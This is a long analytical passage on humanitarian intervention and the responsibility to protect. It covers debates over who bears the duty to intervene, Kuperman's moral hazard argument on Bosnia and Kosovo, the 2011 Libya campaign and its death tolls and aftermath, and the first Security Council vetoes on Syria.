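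Pattison's ranking gives a clear answer to who should have gone to Rwanda or Darfur, but it places a heavier duty on a state that builds an effective army than on one that neglects its army. The same few countries would therefore carry most of the burden, and others would have a reason to stay weak. Someone would also have to apply the ranking, and governments would dispute which of them was the most effective, much as they dispute whether a case qualifies at all.

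Other philosophers, including Kok-Chor Tan, have replied that a duty still binds even if it has not been assigned to anyone in particular. If people cannot fulfil a duty without dividing it up, they have a duty to agree on a division beforehand. States already do this for peacekeeping expenses. UN members pay by a fixed scale based mainly on national income, and a government that stops paying runs up a debt that others can see.

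They have had less success with soldiers. The Charter's plan for standing agreements to supply troops was never carried out. After Rwanda, Denmark and other countries set up a brigade to deploy quickly on UN missions, but they closed it in 2009 after using it only once as a substantial force. From 2007 the European Union kept two battlegroups of about 1,500 soldiers each on call, on a rota, so every participating government knew when its turn would come. In late 2008, with rebels advancing on the city of Goma in eastern Congo, Ban asked the EU for a temporary force to protect civilians until more peacekeepers arrived, but the EU did not send the battlegroups.

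Unlike R2P, a rota can identify the state that is failing to act. But governments kept the right to refuse each deployment and faced almost no consequences for refusing. An agreement that assigned the duty in advance would probably need either a penalty for states that default or a force that could deploy without new approval from each government. No major power has accepted either.

### Rescue as a reason to rebel

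The other objection concerns the people who expect help. Insurance can make people careless. A driver with good theft cover may park in a cheaper, less secure place, and one whose car is insured for more than it is worth may arrange to have it stolen. Economists call this moral hazard. Alan Kuperman, who also studied the timetable for a rescue in Rwanda, applied the idea to rebellion in *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (2008). He argued that a promise to rescue people from massacre encourages some of their leaders to start revolts that provoke massacres, and that the rescue often comes too late to prevent them.

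He started from the claim that governments seldom slaughter a group that has not challenged them. He cited one study in which the victims had challenged the state's authority in at least 30 of 44 cases of mass killing between 1943 and 1988. He therefore asked why a weak group would start a fight that it expected to end in its own slaughter, and he considered five explanations. The rebels may not believe the state's threats, may expect slaughter whatever they do, may think they can win alone, may expect rescue, or may be acting irrationally. To choose between these explanations, he interviewed at least a dozen leaders each from Bosnia and Kosovo and checked their accounts against press reports from the time and interviews with their opponents.

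In Bosnia, he argued, the Bosniac leaders knew what secession would bring. The Bosnian Serb leader, Radovan Karadžić, had warned in parliament in October 1991 that the Muslim people might disappear if there was war. Hasan Čengić, who ran the secret arms purchases, told Kuperman that they knew they could not defend themselves. They also did not think violence was inevitable, since Bosniacs had full rights in Yugoslavia. In July 1991 Alija Izetbegović agreed to terms for staying in Yugoslavia, and his party renounced them within days. In February and March 1992 his side twice accepted, then dropped, a European plan to divide Bosnia into ethnic cantons before independence. The plan would have given the Bosniacs 44 per cent of the land, in line with their share of the population.

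Kuperman argued that Bosniac leaders were waiting for foreign recognition, which they believed would bring military protection. Haris Silajdžić, later the foreign minister, called the negotiations "a farce to buy legitimacy". American officials encouraged this strategy by urging Izetbegović to abandon the canton plan. Warren Zimmermann, the American ambassador in Belgrade, hoped that recognition would deter the Serbs, but the United States had no plan to fight if it didn't. Bosniac leaders expected perhaps several thousand deaths, as in Croatia, but about 100,000 people died. The 1995 peace divided the country in roughly the way those leaders had rejected.

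The evidence from Kosovo is more direct. The Albanians there had suffered far worse discrimination than the Bosniacs, but for most of the 1990s they followed Ibrahim Rugova in boycotting the state and running their own schools and clinics. In late 1997 the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) began repeatedly shooting Serbian police. One of its founders, Emrush Xhemajli, told Kuperman that these attacks had no military value. Hashim Thaçi, its political leader, said they had known that any armed action would bring ruthless retaliation against civilians. An Albanian negotiator, Dugi Gorani, said everyone realised that each civilian death brought intervention closer.

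Western pressure then helped the KLA. In October 1998 the American envoy Richard Holbrooke threatened air strikes, and Milošević agreed to a ceasefire and withdrew troops. The KLA moved back into the territory and resumed its attacks. Kuperman thought that without the threat Serbia might have ended the revolt with a few hundred deaths, instead of the roughly 10,000 that occurred. His estimate leaves out the people whom the fighting had driven from their homes before the ceasefire, and Serbia might not have let them return.

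Kuperman accepted that intervention had saved thousands of lives and might have deterred some attacks, and he did not claim that the prospect of rescue causes all mass killing. He also reported that most of the Bosniac leaders said they would still have seceded if they had known what was coming, but only after finding more weapons and foreign support.

### A model with three players

Promises of rescue could still reduce killing overall if they deter governments more than they encourage rebels. In *The Road to Hell?*, Kydd and Straus (2013) compare the two effects using a mathematical model of a government, a rebel group and an outside power. *Subsidizing Rebels, Taxing Atrocities* (Kydd 2017) describes the order of moves. The government and the rebels first bargain. If bargaining fails, they fight, and the government chooses how many atrocities to commit. The outside power then decides whether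 to intervene.

A government that expects intervention has a reason to commit fewer atrocities. Rebels who expect it have a reason to demand more and to risk war, because war will do them less harm and they are more likely to win. A stronger promise of rescue could therefore lead to more wars with less killing in each.

Kydd and Straus found that the damage is limited when the outside power is fairly neutral between the sides and decision-makers face other penalties, presumably including sanctions or prosecution. They concluded that, with suitable institutions, a stronger commitment to stop atrocities would lower the expected level of atrocities.

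An example with invented numbers illustrates why neutrality matters, though it is much simpler than their model and leaves out the government's choices. Suppose a successful rebellion is worth 100 to its leaders, and they lose 20 by fighting, whether or not they win. Alone they have a 10 per cent chance of winning, so rebelling is worth 10 minus 20, a loss of 10. With rescue their chance is 60 per cent, so rebelling is worth 60 minus 20, a gain of 40. If the probability of rescue is *p*, rebelling is worth −10 + 50*p*. This is positive once *p* is above 20 per cent, so the leaders can think rescue is unlikely and still choose to fight.

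Changing the assumptions moves that threshold a long way:

| Assumption | Chance of winning with rescue | Cost of fighting | Rebellion pays if rescue is likelier than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescuer helps the rebels win | 60% | 20 | 20% |
| Same, but leaders give more weight to civilian deaths | 60% | 50 | 80% |
| Rescuer stops the killing but does not help the rebels win | 10% | 20 without rescue, 5 with it | 67% |

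Even a neutral rescuer makes rebellion more attractive in this example, because it reduces the harm of losing. *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization*, a later paper, similarly finds, using a different model, that interventions that make war less destructive for everyone make it more likely.

Kydd's later work was more cautious about helping one side. He found that aiding rebels regardless of the government's conduct leads the government to commit more atrocities to compensate. Strikes that punish particular atrocities do better, though they may prolong the war by encouraging the rebels to continue. In *Penalizing Atrocities* (Kydd 2022), he again found that outside attempts to balance power between the two sides cause more atrocities and a longer war.

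A neutral rescue is difficult because, when the government is doing most of the killing, soldiers who stop it will usually help the rebels, even if they are ordered to stay neutral. The model shows that a well-designed promise could save lives on balance, but it does not show that any actual protector has made one.

### Which came first

Bellamy and Williams (2012), in *On the limits of moral hazard*, answered Kuperman by arguing that repression usually comes before any hope of rescue. People rebel because a government or its militias are already attacking them, so withdrawing the promise of rescue would not stop them from rebelling. The start of the war in Darfur supports this argument. Militias had been raiding non-Arab villages for years before the rebels launched their campaign in 2003. Western governments were then preoccupied with Iraq and a separate peace process in southern Sudan,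 and the rebels had little reason to expect foreign troops.

Kuperman's statistics do not settle the order of events either, because a finding that most victim groups had challenged the state does not show what the state had done to them first. In a footnote about another study, he conceded that atrocities may create popular support for guerrillas rather than result from it. He also cited figures from 1995 in which only 22 of 268 disadvantaged ethnic groups were fighting a serious rebellion. The Gulf War, the Kurdish safe haven in Iraq and several UN missions had all taken place by then, so hope of rescue was evidently not enough to start a revolt in most places.

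Kuperman's Bosnian case has two further problems. The Bosnian Serbs proclaimed their own republic in January 1992, before the independence referendum, so a war over territory might have come anyway. Much of the help Izetbegović said he expected was defence of a recognised state against an invader, as in Kuwait in 1991, and Kuperman's own definition of humanitarian intervention excludes such defence. Kuperman replied in effect that the United States had recognised Bosnia to prevent a massacre. That is true of Washington's motives but doesn't show what Izetbegović expected.

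Moral hazard seems better supported as an account of how rebels behave once foreign governments are paying attention. The KLA used a Western ceasefire to regroup. In Darfur, the promise of R2P came too late to start the war, but it changed the politics of the 2006 peace talks, according to African Arguments' *R2P in Theory and Politics (3)* (2009). One rebel leader, Abdel Wahid al-Nur, refused to sign that May after asking for guarantees like those in Bosnia. The post also stresses that this does not change who was responsible for the atrocities of 2003 and 2004. Two wars in the former Yugoslavia and one in Sudan are a small sample, and the two sides also dispute the case of Libya in 2011.

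Kuperman argued in *Mitigating the Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (2007) that outside powers should not intervene for rebels unless the state's retaliation is grossly disproportionate. He also proposed that they deliver aid in ways that help fighters as little as possible, and that they not force a government to give up power or territory unless they first send enough troops to protect civilians from the backlash. He wanted them to spend heavily on persuading governments to address the grievances of groups that stay peaceful.

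The rule against helping rebels can punish the wrong people. An insurer who refuses to pay a careless driver punishes the driver, but a protector who stays away because militants provoked a massacre mostly punishes villagers who had no say in it. The militants may also know that outsiders will find it hard to stay away. Rewarding peaceful groups avoids that problem. Veton Surroi, a Kosovo Albanian journalist, warned in 1996 that the West was pouring resources into Bosnia after its war while neglecting Kosovo, where Rugova's movement had kept the peace for years. The KLA began its main campaign less than two years later.

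## Libya, 2011: protection that became regime change

In March 2011 the Security Council authorised states to use force against a functioning government to protect the people it ruled. *R2P and Intervention after Libya* (Dietrich, 2013) describes this as the first time the UN had done so in the name of R2P. The intervention avoided both the delay of Rwanda and the illegality of Kosovo, because aircraft were over Libya two days after the Council voted to approve their mission. Seven months later the government had fallen and its leader was dead, and people still disagree about whether the intervention saved lives or led to more deaths.

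### The uprising

Muammar Gaddafi had ruled Libya since a coup in 1969. He favoured the west of the country over the north-east, where the king he had deposed came from, and he crushed every revolt against him. In the worst known killing, in 1996, guards shot about 1,200 inmates at Abu Salim prison in Tripoli, the capital. In the 2000s he gave up his nuclear programme and let his son Saif al-Islam release political prisoners and talk about a constitution.

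In early 2011 protests brought down the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, Libya's neighbours. Demonstrations began in Benghazi, the main city of eastern Libya, on 15 February, and by 20 February rebels had taken the city's army garrison. Several ministers defected, and one became head of the rebels' political body, the National Transitional Council. The rebels pushed west along the coast for nearly two weeks and got about halfway to Tripoli. The government then counter-attacked and drove them back to Benghazi in ten days, according to *Did the R2P Foster Violence in Libya?* (Kuperman 2019).

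Early reports from Libya greatly overstated the number of deaths. News media reported more than 2,000 dead in Benghazi alone in the first days, but Human Rights Watch later counted 233 in the whole country. MERIP's *Libya's Lessons* (2012) points out that the toll was 233 when Libya's deputy ambassador to the UN defected and warned of genocide.

It is less clear who started the violence. Kuperman argues that protesters did in all four cities where fighting first broke out. A commission of inquiry appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that government forces had used excessive force against demonstrators in the early days. Both could be true, since violence by some protesters would not justify firing on a later crowd.

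Gaddafi's speeches made the danger sound worse. On 22 February he called the protesters cockroaches on television and promised to hunt them down house by house. On 17 March, with his troops approaching Benghazi, he said on the radio that they would show no mercy to those who resisted. In the same speech he said anyone who laid down his weapons would be safe. Governments that wanted to intervene mostly quoted the threat, while their critics have mostly quoted the offer of safety.

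### Sanctions, then force

The Council first tried measures short of force. In Resolution 1970, on 26 February, it unanimously imposed an arms embargo, froze the assets of Gaddafi and several of his children, and banned them and other officials from travelling. It also referred Libya to the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for atrocity crimes. The court otherwise had no jurisdiction there because Libya had not joined it. Libya's delegate, who had turned against Gaddafi, welcomed the decision and appealed to army officers to support their people, according to the United Nations' *In Swift, Decisive Action, Security Council Imposes Tough Measures on Libyan Regime* (2011).

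The referral may have made a peaceful exit harder for Gaddafi. The Court issued a warrant for him in June, so he faced arrest in more than a hundred countries and had fewer places to go into exile. The Council could have asked the Court to suspend the case for a year at a time, but never did.

On 12 March the Arab League, which had suspended Libya from its meetings, asked the Council for a no-fly zone and for safe areas in places exposed to shelling. Five days later France, Britain, the United States and Lebanon brought a much broader text to a vote. Alain Juppé, France's foreign minister, told the Council that it had "perhaps only a matter of hours". The text passed as Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining.

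The resolution needed nine votes and received ten, three of them from Gabon, Nigeria and South Africa. If two of those countries had abstained, it would have failed without a veto.

The United Nations' *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya* (2011) gives the full text of the resolution. The Council demanded an immediate ceasefire and an end to all attacks on civilians (paragraph 1) and noted the African Union's plan to send a committee of leaders to arrange talks (paragraph 2). It allowed states to take "all necessary measures", the usual diplomatic phrase for force, "to protect civilians and civilian populated areas under threat of attack" (paragraph 4). This permission covered all of Libya, "including Benghazi", but excluded "a foreign occupation force of any form". Separate paragraphs created the no-fly zone.

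The authorisation had no expiry date, so opponents of the bombing could revoke it only with a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed.

Dietrich attributes the outcome to a rare set of conditions. A massacre appeared imminent, several regional organisations wanted action, and Gaddafi had quarrelled with most of his neighbours and had no major ties to Russia or China. China's delegate said that his government had serious difficulty with the text but had let it pass out of regard for the Arab League and the African Union.

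### From halting an advance to winning a war

Government tanks were in the western suburbs of Benghazi when French aircraft attacked their column on 19 March. American and British missiles destroyed much of Libya's air defence that night. The threat to the city ended within about a day. NATO commanded all operations from 31 March until 31 October. The whole campaign lasted 226 days by the Institute for the Study of War's count.

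NATO's *Operation Unified Protector Final Mission Stats* (2011) lists more than 26,500 flights, including over 9,700 "strike sorties", which were sent to identify and attack targets and many of which returned without dropping a bomb. The alliance flew about 45 strike sorties a day, roughly a third of the rate over Kosovo in 1999. It reported destroying over 5,900 military targets, including more than 600 tanks and armoured vehicles, and it lost nobody in combat.

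The purpose of the bombing changed within a month. On 28 March President Obama said that widening the mission to include regime change would be a mistake. In mid-April Obama, British Prime Minister David Cameron and French President Nicolas Sarkozy wrote in a joint article that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that NATO had to continue its operations as long as he was in power. Since Gaddafi would not leave voluntarily, those two positions were hard to reconcile.

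Foreign help to the rebels grew over the summer. France dropped weapons to fighters in the mountains south-west of Tripoli, and British and French officers advised rebel commanders. Qatar, which also supplied aircraft to the coalition, sent arms, trainers and hundreds of its own soldiers. Meanwhile, NATO ships were enforcing the arms embargo. They hailed over 3,100 vessels, boarded about 300 and turned away eleven.

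Tripoli fell in late August. The rebels then besieged Sirte, Gaddafi's home town, while NATO continued to bomb its defenders. On 20 October NATO aircraft hit a convoy in which Gaddafi was trying to escape. Rebels found him in a drainage pipe and killed him.

### The African Union's plan

On 10 March, the African Union drew up a different plan to stop the fighting. It called for an immediate ceasefire, access for aid, protection of foreigners (including the many African migrants in Libya) and talks on a transition. The presidents on the African Union's committee intended to fly to Libya on 20 March, but the coalition had begun bombing the day before and refused them permission to enter.

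The delegation arrived three weeks later. Jacob Zuma, South Africa's president, announced on 10 April that Gaddafi had accepted the plan. The next day the delegation went to Benghazi, where a crowd protested against the plan and the Transitional Council rejected it because it did not require Gaddafi and his sons to leave.

The rebels had good reason to doubt Gaddafi. His government announced a ceasefire on 18 March, and its troops attacked Benghazi the next morning. They were still shelling Misrata, a besieged port east of Tripoli, when Zuma arrived. But NATO's aircraft also gave the rebels a reason to refuse any compromise, by making them likely to win. Kuperman regards this as a case of the moral hazard he had described in the Balkans, in which hope of rescue keeps a weaker side fighting.

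The coalition never really tested the plan. It could have told the rebels that air support depended on their accepting monitored talks, and offered to stop bombing if Gaddafi withdrew his troops. African governments resented being ignored, especially because three of them had supplied the votes that made the campaign legal.

### Whether the mandate allowed it

NATO governments relied on the breadth of paragraph 4. It authorised "all necessary measures", limited only by their purpose, which covered every populated area under threat. Gaddafi's forces endangered people in Tripoli and Misrata as well as Benghazi, so striking his headquarters or supply lines could count as protection. The ban on an occupation force did not obviously exclude a few dozen advisers. American and British lawyers also argued that states could arm the rebels, because the Council had authorised force "notwithstanding"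 the embargo's main paragraph.

The opposing reading starts from the ceasefire demanded in paragraph 1 of Resolution 1973. A state that helps one side advance across the country is not seeking a ceasefire. The siege of Sirte is the hardest episode to justify. The rebels were attacking a populated area, and a protector with no stake in who won would have had to consider defending the civilians who lived there.

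Some delegates objected to the ambiguity at the time. Vitaly Churkin, Russia's ambassador, complained on the night of the vote that nobody had answered his questions about who would enforce the resolution and what the limits would be. India's delegate made a similar complaint. Russia could have insisted on limits by threatening a veto, so its later claim that the West had tricked it is only partly convincing. Delegates were also open about their hostility to Gaddafi. Germany's ambassador, explaining his country's abstention, said the Council's intention was to tell Gaddafi and his associates "that their time is over". But Susan Rice, the US ambassador, said the purpose was to protect civilians and that Libyans should decide their own future.

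Gareth Evans, who had co-chaired the commission that devised R2P, supported the authorisation but not all of the campaign. In *Responding to Mass Atrocity Crimes* (Evans 2011), he conceded that NATO had stretched its mandate "to the absolute limit". He accepted that removing the regime may have been the only way to fully protect people in Tripoli. He would still have preferred NATO to keep the no-fly zone, attack forces clearly about to endanger civilians, and otherwise watch and wait.

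Evans admitted that this would probably have meant a longer and messier civil war. That would presumably have killed more Libyans, which he accepted in order to keep the Council willing to act for the next population. His choice is defensible if the Council's trust was valuable enough, but it is odd for a doctrine built around the interests of the people in danger.

### The people NATO killed

Mustafa Abdul Jalil, head of the Transitional Council, said the air strikes were so accurate that they did not harm civilians, and NATO's *We answered the call* repeated his words. Investigators who visited the sites found that the strikes had harmed civilians.

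The UN commission of inquiry examined 20 air strikes and reported in March 2012 that five of them had killed 60 civilians and injured 55. The deadliest was at Majer, a village near Zliten, on 8 August. Bombs hit two houses, and more fell as people came to help, killing 34 in all. In two other cases the commission could find no military reason for the damage. It nevertheless described the campaign as highly precise and thought NATO had been determined to avoid civilian deaths. Human Rights Watch published a study that May covering eight strikes that killed 72 civilians, including 20 women and 24 children. The group criticised NATO for not investigating on the ground.

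These counts overlap, so adding them would count some deaths twice. They are also minimums, since neither team visited every site. Even if the true number was several times higher, NATO's bombs caused a small fraction of the war's deaths. The more serious criticism of the intervention is that it prolonged the war.

### Kuperman's estimate

Alan Kuperman quantified that charge in *A Model Humanitarian Intervention?* (2013). He took the title from the American ambassador to NATO and the alliance's military commander, who had called the Libya intervention a model. The Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya* summarizes the article's reasoning.

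By his account, about 1,000 people, including soldiers and rebels, had died by mid-March. The government had retaken most of the country by then, and the rebels were fleeing towards Egypt. He thought that without NATO the war would have ended about six weeks after it began. Instead it lasted about 36 weeks, until October, and he thought at least 7,000 more people died in the extra months. That brought the total to about 8,000, an increase he put at "at least sevenfold".

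The figure of 8,000 is reasonable but uncertain. Early claims went as high as 30,000. In January 2013 Libya's new government cut its estimate to 4,700 dead on the rebel side, with 2,100 missing, and thought losses on the other side were similar.

The starting figure matters more for his ratio, and it is also disputed. Gaub wrote in a US Army War College monograph that up to 2,000 civilians had died by the time the Council voted. If 2,000 had died by then and 7,000 more died afterwards, the final toll was 4.5 times the toll at the time of the vote.

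Both ratios depend on Kuperman's assumption that, without the intervention, the government would have taken Benghazi quickly and would not have killed many people there. He gave two main reasons for expecting restraint.

Kuperman found no bloodbath in the places that Gaddafi's forces had already recaptured, including Ajdabiya, Zawiya and much of Misrata, and concluded that there was "virtually no risk" of one in Benghazi. Human Rights Watch reported that only 30 of the 949 people wounded in Misrata in the first seven weeks were women or children. That is about 3 per cent, much lower than random shelling of a city would produce. In the same period 257 people died, out of a population of 400,000.

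### How far the evidence goes

Kuperman's claim that the army never used indiscriminate force is too strong. Most of the injured in the Misrata figures were men, but many men in a besieged city are not fighters, and families keep children indoors when there is shooting. The air campaign, which began about four weeks into the seven weeks the figures cover, may partly explain the low death rate. Human Rights Watch itself documented government forces firing rockets and cluster munitions into residential parts of Misrata in April 2011.

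The commission of inquiry found that Gaddafi's forces had committed crimes against humanity, including murder, torture and enforced disappearance. In August, as Tripoli fell, guards shot dozens of prisoners held in a warehouse. These crimes suggest that a victorious government would have gone on killing in prisons after the fighting stopped and the journalists left, though they don't prove that the army would have slaughtered people in Benghazi in March.

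The recaptured towns are better evidence, but still thin, because the army had held some of them for only a few days when the bombing started. Human rights groups were already collecting the names of people who had disappeared. Benghazi also differed from these towns because it was the centre of the revolt and had more than 600,000 people. The National Interest's *Don't Blame NATO for Libya* argues that Kuperman relies on the most optimistic version of events and on a dictator's promises. Gaddafi had promised both to spare the rebels and to root them out from house to house, and little in his history suggested he would be forgiving. The Abu Salim massacre supports that view but also gives a rough scale, since it killed about 1,200 people and was the only large massacre Kuperman could find in four decades of Gaddafi's rule.

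The assumption of a quick victory is also doubtful because Misrata, which was smaller than Benghazi and surrounded, had held out for about four weeks before NATO bombed anything. A column of tanks and artillery could have shelled Benghazi and taken its main roads, but holding a hostile city of that size would have been harder. Several outcomes were therefore possible, and the verdict on NATO depends a good deal on which one is assumed. The table below starts from Kuperman's figures of 1,000 dead by mid-March and 8,000 in the actual war, and its other figures are illustrative.

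| What might have happened without NATO | Deaths by October 2011 | The actual toll of 8,000 is |
|---|---|---|
| Benghazi falls quickly with little killing (Kuperman's assumption) | 1,000 | 8 times as high |
| Benghazi falls and the government kills as many as at Abu Salim | 2,200 | 3.6 times as high |
| The war drags on at about 1,000 deaths a month, close to its early pace | 8,000 | The same |
| The government kills 10,000 people in Benghazi | 11,000 | About a quarter lower |

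The last row is not far-fetched. When Syria's government retook the city of Hama from Islamist rebels in 1982, it killed 10,000 people or more by most estimates, and Hama was smaller than Benghazi. But assuming a quick government victory, the intervention would have broken even on expected deaths only if a massacre of 10,000 had been about 70 per cent likely, or one of 30,000 about 23 per cent likely. Nothing known about Gaddafi's forces in March 2011 justifies either probability.

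NATO's defenders have a stronger case if the alternative to intervention was a long war. The Cato Institute's *No, Libya Intervention Wasn't Humanitarian Success* accepts that the rebels might have held out without help, but predicts that people would then have kept dying at about the 2011 rate, roughly a fifth of Syria's annual toll. At that rate, a war without NATO would have had to last more than about eight months for the intervention to have saved lives.

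Kuperman is probably right that the campaign as fought led to more deaths by October 2011 than it prevented, but his sevenfold figure is at the top of a wide range. His argument also applies mostly to the seven months after Benghazi was safe. The strikes of 19 March killed few civilians and removed the risk of the worst outcomes. A coalition that had stopped there and used its air power to press for talks might have achieved most of the benefit with far fewer deaths, although nobody knows whether either side would have negotiated.

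### The case for the intervention

Early assessments were much more favorable. Soderlund, Najem and Roberts quote one that said NATO had saved "tens of thousands of lives", which would be true only if, without the intervention, Gaddafi would have carried out a massacre far larger than any he had before.

The American political scientist Robert Pape made a more careful argument in the journal *International Security* in 2012. He thought genocide was too high a threshold for intervention, because most of the victims would be dead by the time anyone could prove it. He proposed three conditions instead. The government must be carrying out a campaign of mass killing that has already taken thousands of lives and is likely to take thousands more. The interveners must have a plan that would cause them almost no casualties. They must also have a workable strategy for lasting local security, so that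 the rescue does not lead to open-ended chaos. Pape concluded that Libya met these conditions.

The second condition clearly held. Whether the first held depends on whose death count one uses, since Kuperman's figure of 1,000 included fighters. The third looked plausible in the summer of 2012, when Libyans voted peacefully in their first free national election in decades, but it has looked less plausible every year since. Libya ended up failing Pape's test, which is part of why the test is useful.

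Others defend the decision by what leaders knew when they took it. In *Who Lost Libya*, a 2015 reply to Kuperman in *Foreign Affairs*, former Obama officials Derek Chollet and Ben Fishman wrote that diplomats, intelligence agencies, journalists and witnesses were reporting an emergency, and that Kuperman's case is seductive only in hindsight. They also dismissed his idea that the West should have worked with Saif al-Islam on reform. Their argument is a fair defence of the first strikes, but a much weaker defence of decisions taken in May or July, when there was time to check the reports and the army was nowhere near Benghazi.

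### The British inquiry

The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee, a cross-party body, spent more than a year examining Britain's part in the war and published its report, *Libya*, on 14 September 2016. According to Forces News' *MPs Slam 'Opportunist' Cameron Over Libya Bombing Campaign*, the committee found that the policy rested on "erroneous assumptions" and an incomplete understanding of the rebellion.

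The committee concluded that the government had failed to see that the threat to civilians was overstated and that the rebels included a significant Islamist element. It did not think the evidence supported the belief that Gaddafi would have ordered a massacre in Benghazi, and it said ministers had taken his rhetoric at face value.

The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee noted that if the urgent aim was to protect Benghazi, the coalition had achieved it in less than 24 hours. By the summer, the committee found, a limited intervention had drifted into an "opportunist policy of regime change". Crispin Blunt, its Conservative chairman, told Middle East Eye that political engagement might have protected civilians and brought reform at a lower cost, and that Britain would have lost nothing by trying it.

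The committee found no coherent strategy for Libya after Gaddafi. Britain had spent about £320 million on the bombing and about £25 million on reconstruction. The committee held Cameron ultimately responsible. He had declined to give evidence, and he resigned from Parliament two days before publication.

The committee's finding about Benghazi is less independent of Kuperman's work than it seems, because the committee used some of the same evidence about Misrata and the recaptured towns. The Foreign Office replied that Gaddafi had been unpredictable and had the means and motive to carry out his threats. The criticism of the planning is much harder to answer. Obama had already said in April 2016 that failing to plan for the aftermath was probably the worst mistake of his presidency, although he still thought intervening was right.

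### After the protectors left

On 27 October 2011 the Security Council voted to end the authorisation on 31 October, although Jalil had just asked NATO to stay until the end of the year. No foreign force replaced NATO. The Council had ruled out an occupation, Libya's new leaders did not want foreign troops, and no government was pressing to send any. After the Kosovo war NATO had led a force of up to 50,000 into a province of about two million people. In Libya, which had about six million, the UN sent a political mission with a couple of hundred staff.

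Hundreds of militias armed during the war did not disband afterward. Fighters from Misrata accused the nearby town of Tawergha of having supported Gaddafi and drove out its 30,000 mostly black residents. Human Rights Watch said in 2012 that the victors' abuses might amount to crimes against humanity. The new authorities and the militias held about 8,000 detainees, and guards tortured many of them. The detainees and the people of Tawergha needed protection as much as the people of Benghazi had, but by then the outside powers had ended their intervention, and the perpetrators were their former allies.

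The damage spread beyond Libya. Tuareg soldiers from Mali who had served Gaddafi went home with their weapons and in early 2012 started a rebellion that jihadist groups soon took over. Up to 15,000 portable anti-aircraft missiles were unaccounted for that year.

Libya went through seven prime ministers in less than four years, and in 2014 it split between two governments, one in Tripoli and one in the east. Oil output fell to about a third of its former level. The World Bank reported in 2016 that income per head had dropped by almost two-thirds. Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held parts of Iraq and Syria, captured Sirte in 2015. According to *Ten Myths About the 2011 Intervention in Libya* (2016), the group's fighters also attacked oil terminals, bombed a police training camp at Zliten and tried to seize a town in Tunisia. American air strikes and Misratan militias drove Islamic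 State out of Sirte at the end of 2016.

Outside powers returned to back rival sides. Egypt, the United Arab Emirates and Russian mercenaries supported Khalifa Haftar, the commander who dominated the east and attacked Tripoli in April 2019. Turkey sent drones and troops to the Tripoli government and defeated him there. The two sides signed a ceasefire in October 2020, and large-scale war has not resumed. A national election planned for December 2021 never took place. In September 2023 two neglected dams collapsed above the eastern city of Derna during a storm, and the flood killed thousands.

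At the start of 2026 Libya still had rival administrations in Tripoli and the east, and had not held a national election since 2014. Oil production had recovered to most of its pre-war level. Militias still occasionally fought each other in the capital and, along with smugglers, held migrants for ransom. In February gunmen killed Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, who had tried to run for president. The International Criminal Court's prosecutor was still reporting to the Security Council under Resolution 1970 (Khan 2025, *Statement of ICC Prosecutor Karim A.A. Khan KC*), and the first suspect in the court's Libyan cases had reached The Hague only in December 2025.

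It is hard to say how much of this NATO caused. Gaddafi was 68 in 2011 and had deliberately kept state institutions weak, so his rule might have ended in civil war anyway. Other governments chose to arm Haftar and his enemies. Still, a foreign power that destroys a country's only army takes on some responsibility for what follows. The 2001 commission called this the duty to rebuild, and governments left it out of the 2005 agreement.

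### Whether Libya was a case of R2P at all

Some scholars think critics and supporters have both been judging the wrong thing. In Resolutions 1970 and 1973, the Council referred only to the Libyan authorities' responsibility to protect their population. An essay in the journal Ethics & International Affairs argues that the Council therefore invoked half of R2P, removing Libya's protection against intervention without accepting any duty of its own to rescue people. This suits the permanent members because they remain free to choose whether to intervene.

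Mark Kersten, a researcher writing for the political science site Good Authority, concludes that R2P was not applied in Libya. He cites a study of the debate over Resolution 1973 that found only France and Colombia mentioned the concept, and only as Libya's duty to its own citizens. Canada had sponsored the 2001 commission, yet its government avoided the term and spoke of a resolve to protect civilians. Kersten thinks this was deliberate, since a government that admits a duty in Libya will be asked why it has none in Syria.

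The observation about the wording is correct, but the conclusion depends on which version of R2P is meant. The Council did not accept the responsibility to react that the 2001 commission had wanted outsiders to bear, though it did almost exactly what governments had said in 2005 they were prepared to do. The intervention also reflected the 2005 version's lack of guidance on how a war should be fought and what should follow it.

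Ban Ki-moon said at the time that the Council had clearly affirmed its determination to protect civilians from their own government, and prominent supporters of R2P celebrated the vote as proof that the idea worked. Kersten blames those supporters for what came next. They had claimed Libya as a success for R2P in March, so they could not easily disown the campaign when it turned into regime change.

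## Syria and the reaction against the Libya intervention, 2011 to 2016

Protests against President Bashar al-Assad spread across Syria in mid-March 2011, in the same week that the Security Council voted to allow force in Libya. Assad's police and soldiers shot at the demonstrators, and by early October they had killed close to 3,000 people. Russia and China then vetoed three attempts in ten months to put pressure on him. Many supporters of R2P blamed the vetoes on NATO's conduct in Libya. Evans (2013) argued in *Ending Mass Atrocity Crimes* that the quarrel over the Libyan campaign had paralyzed the Council over Syria.

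If he was right, outside powers that stretch their mandate in one country make rescue less likely in the next, and tighter rules might repair the damage. But such rules would have done little for Syrians if Russia would have shielded Assad anyway.

### Three vetoes in ten months

On 4 October 2011 four European members asked the Security Council to condemn "grave and systematic human rights violations" in Syria and to warn Assad of possible further measures, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution Condemning Syria's Crackdown* (2011). The draft provided for a review after 30 days and urged restraint in supplying arms. Vitaly Churkin, Russia's ambassador, replied that the Council could not consider Syria separately from Libya, and that NATO seemed to regard its Libyan campaign as a model for the future. He also objected to the threat of sanctions.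 China's delegate spoke about sovereignty and dialogue and did not mention Libya.

South Africa, which had voted for the Libya resolution in March, abstained on the Syria draft. Its delegate complained that states had abused recent Council resolutions and gone far beyond what the Council intended. India and Brazil also abstained. India objected mainly that the draft threatened sanctions and did not condemn violence by the opposition, while Brazil wanted more time to seek a consensus.

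The sponsors asked for much less the following February. Their new draft backed an Arab League plan under which Assad would stop the violence, release detainees, withdraw his troops from the cities and allow a Syrian-led political process. It contained no sanctions and did not authorise force. Russia and China vetoed it, while the other 13 members, including India, South Africa and Pakistan, voted for it. Churkin called it unbalanced because it did not propose a way to end attacks by armed groups, and he accused influential states of undermining a settlement by calling for regime change. Neither he nor the Chinese delegate mentions Libya in the United Nations' summary of the meeting, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Syria* (2012). Susan Rice, the American ambassador, said that Syrian forces had killed about 3,000 more civilians since the October veto.

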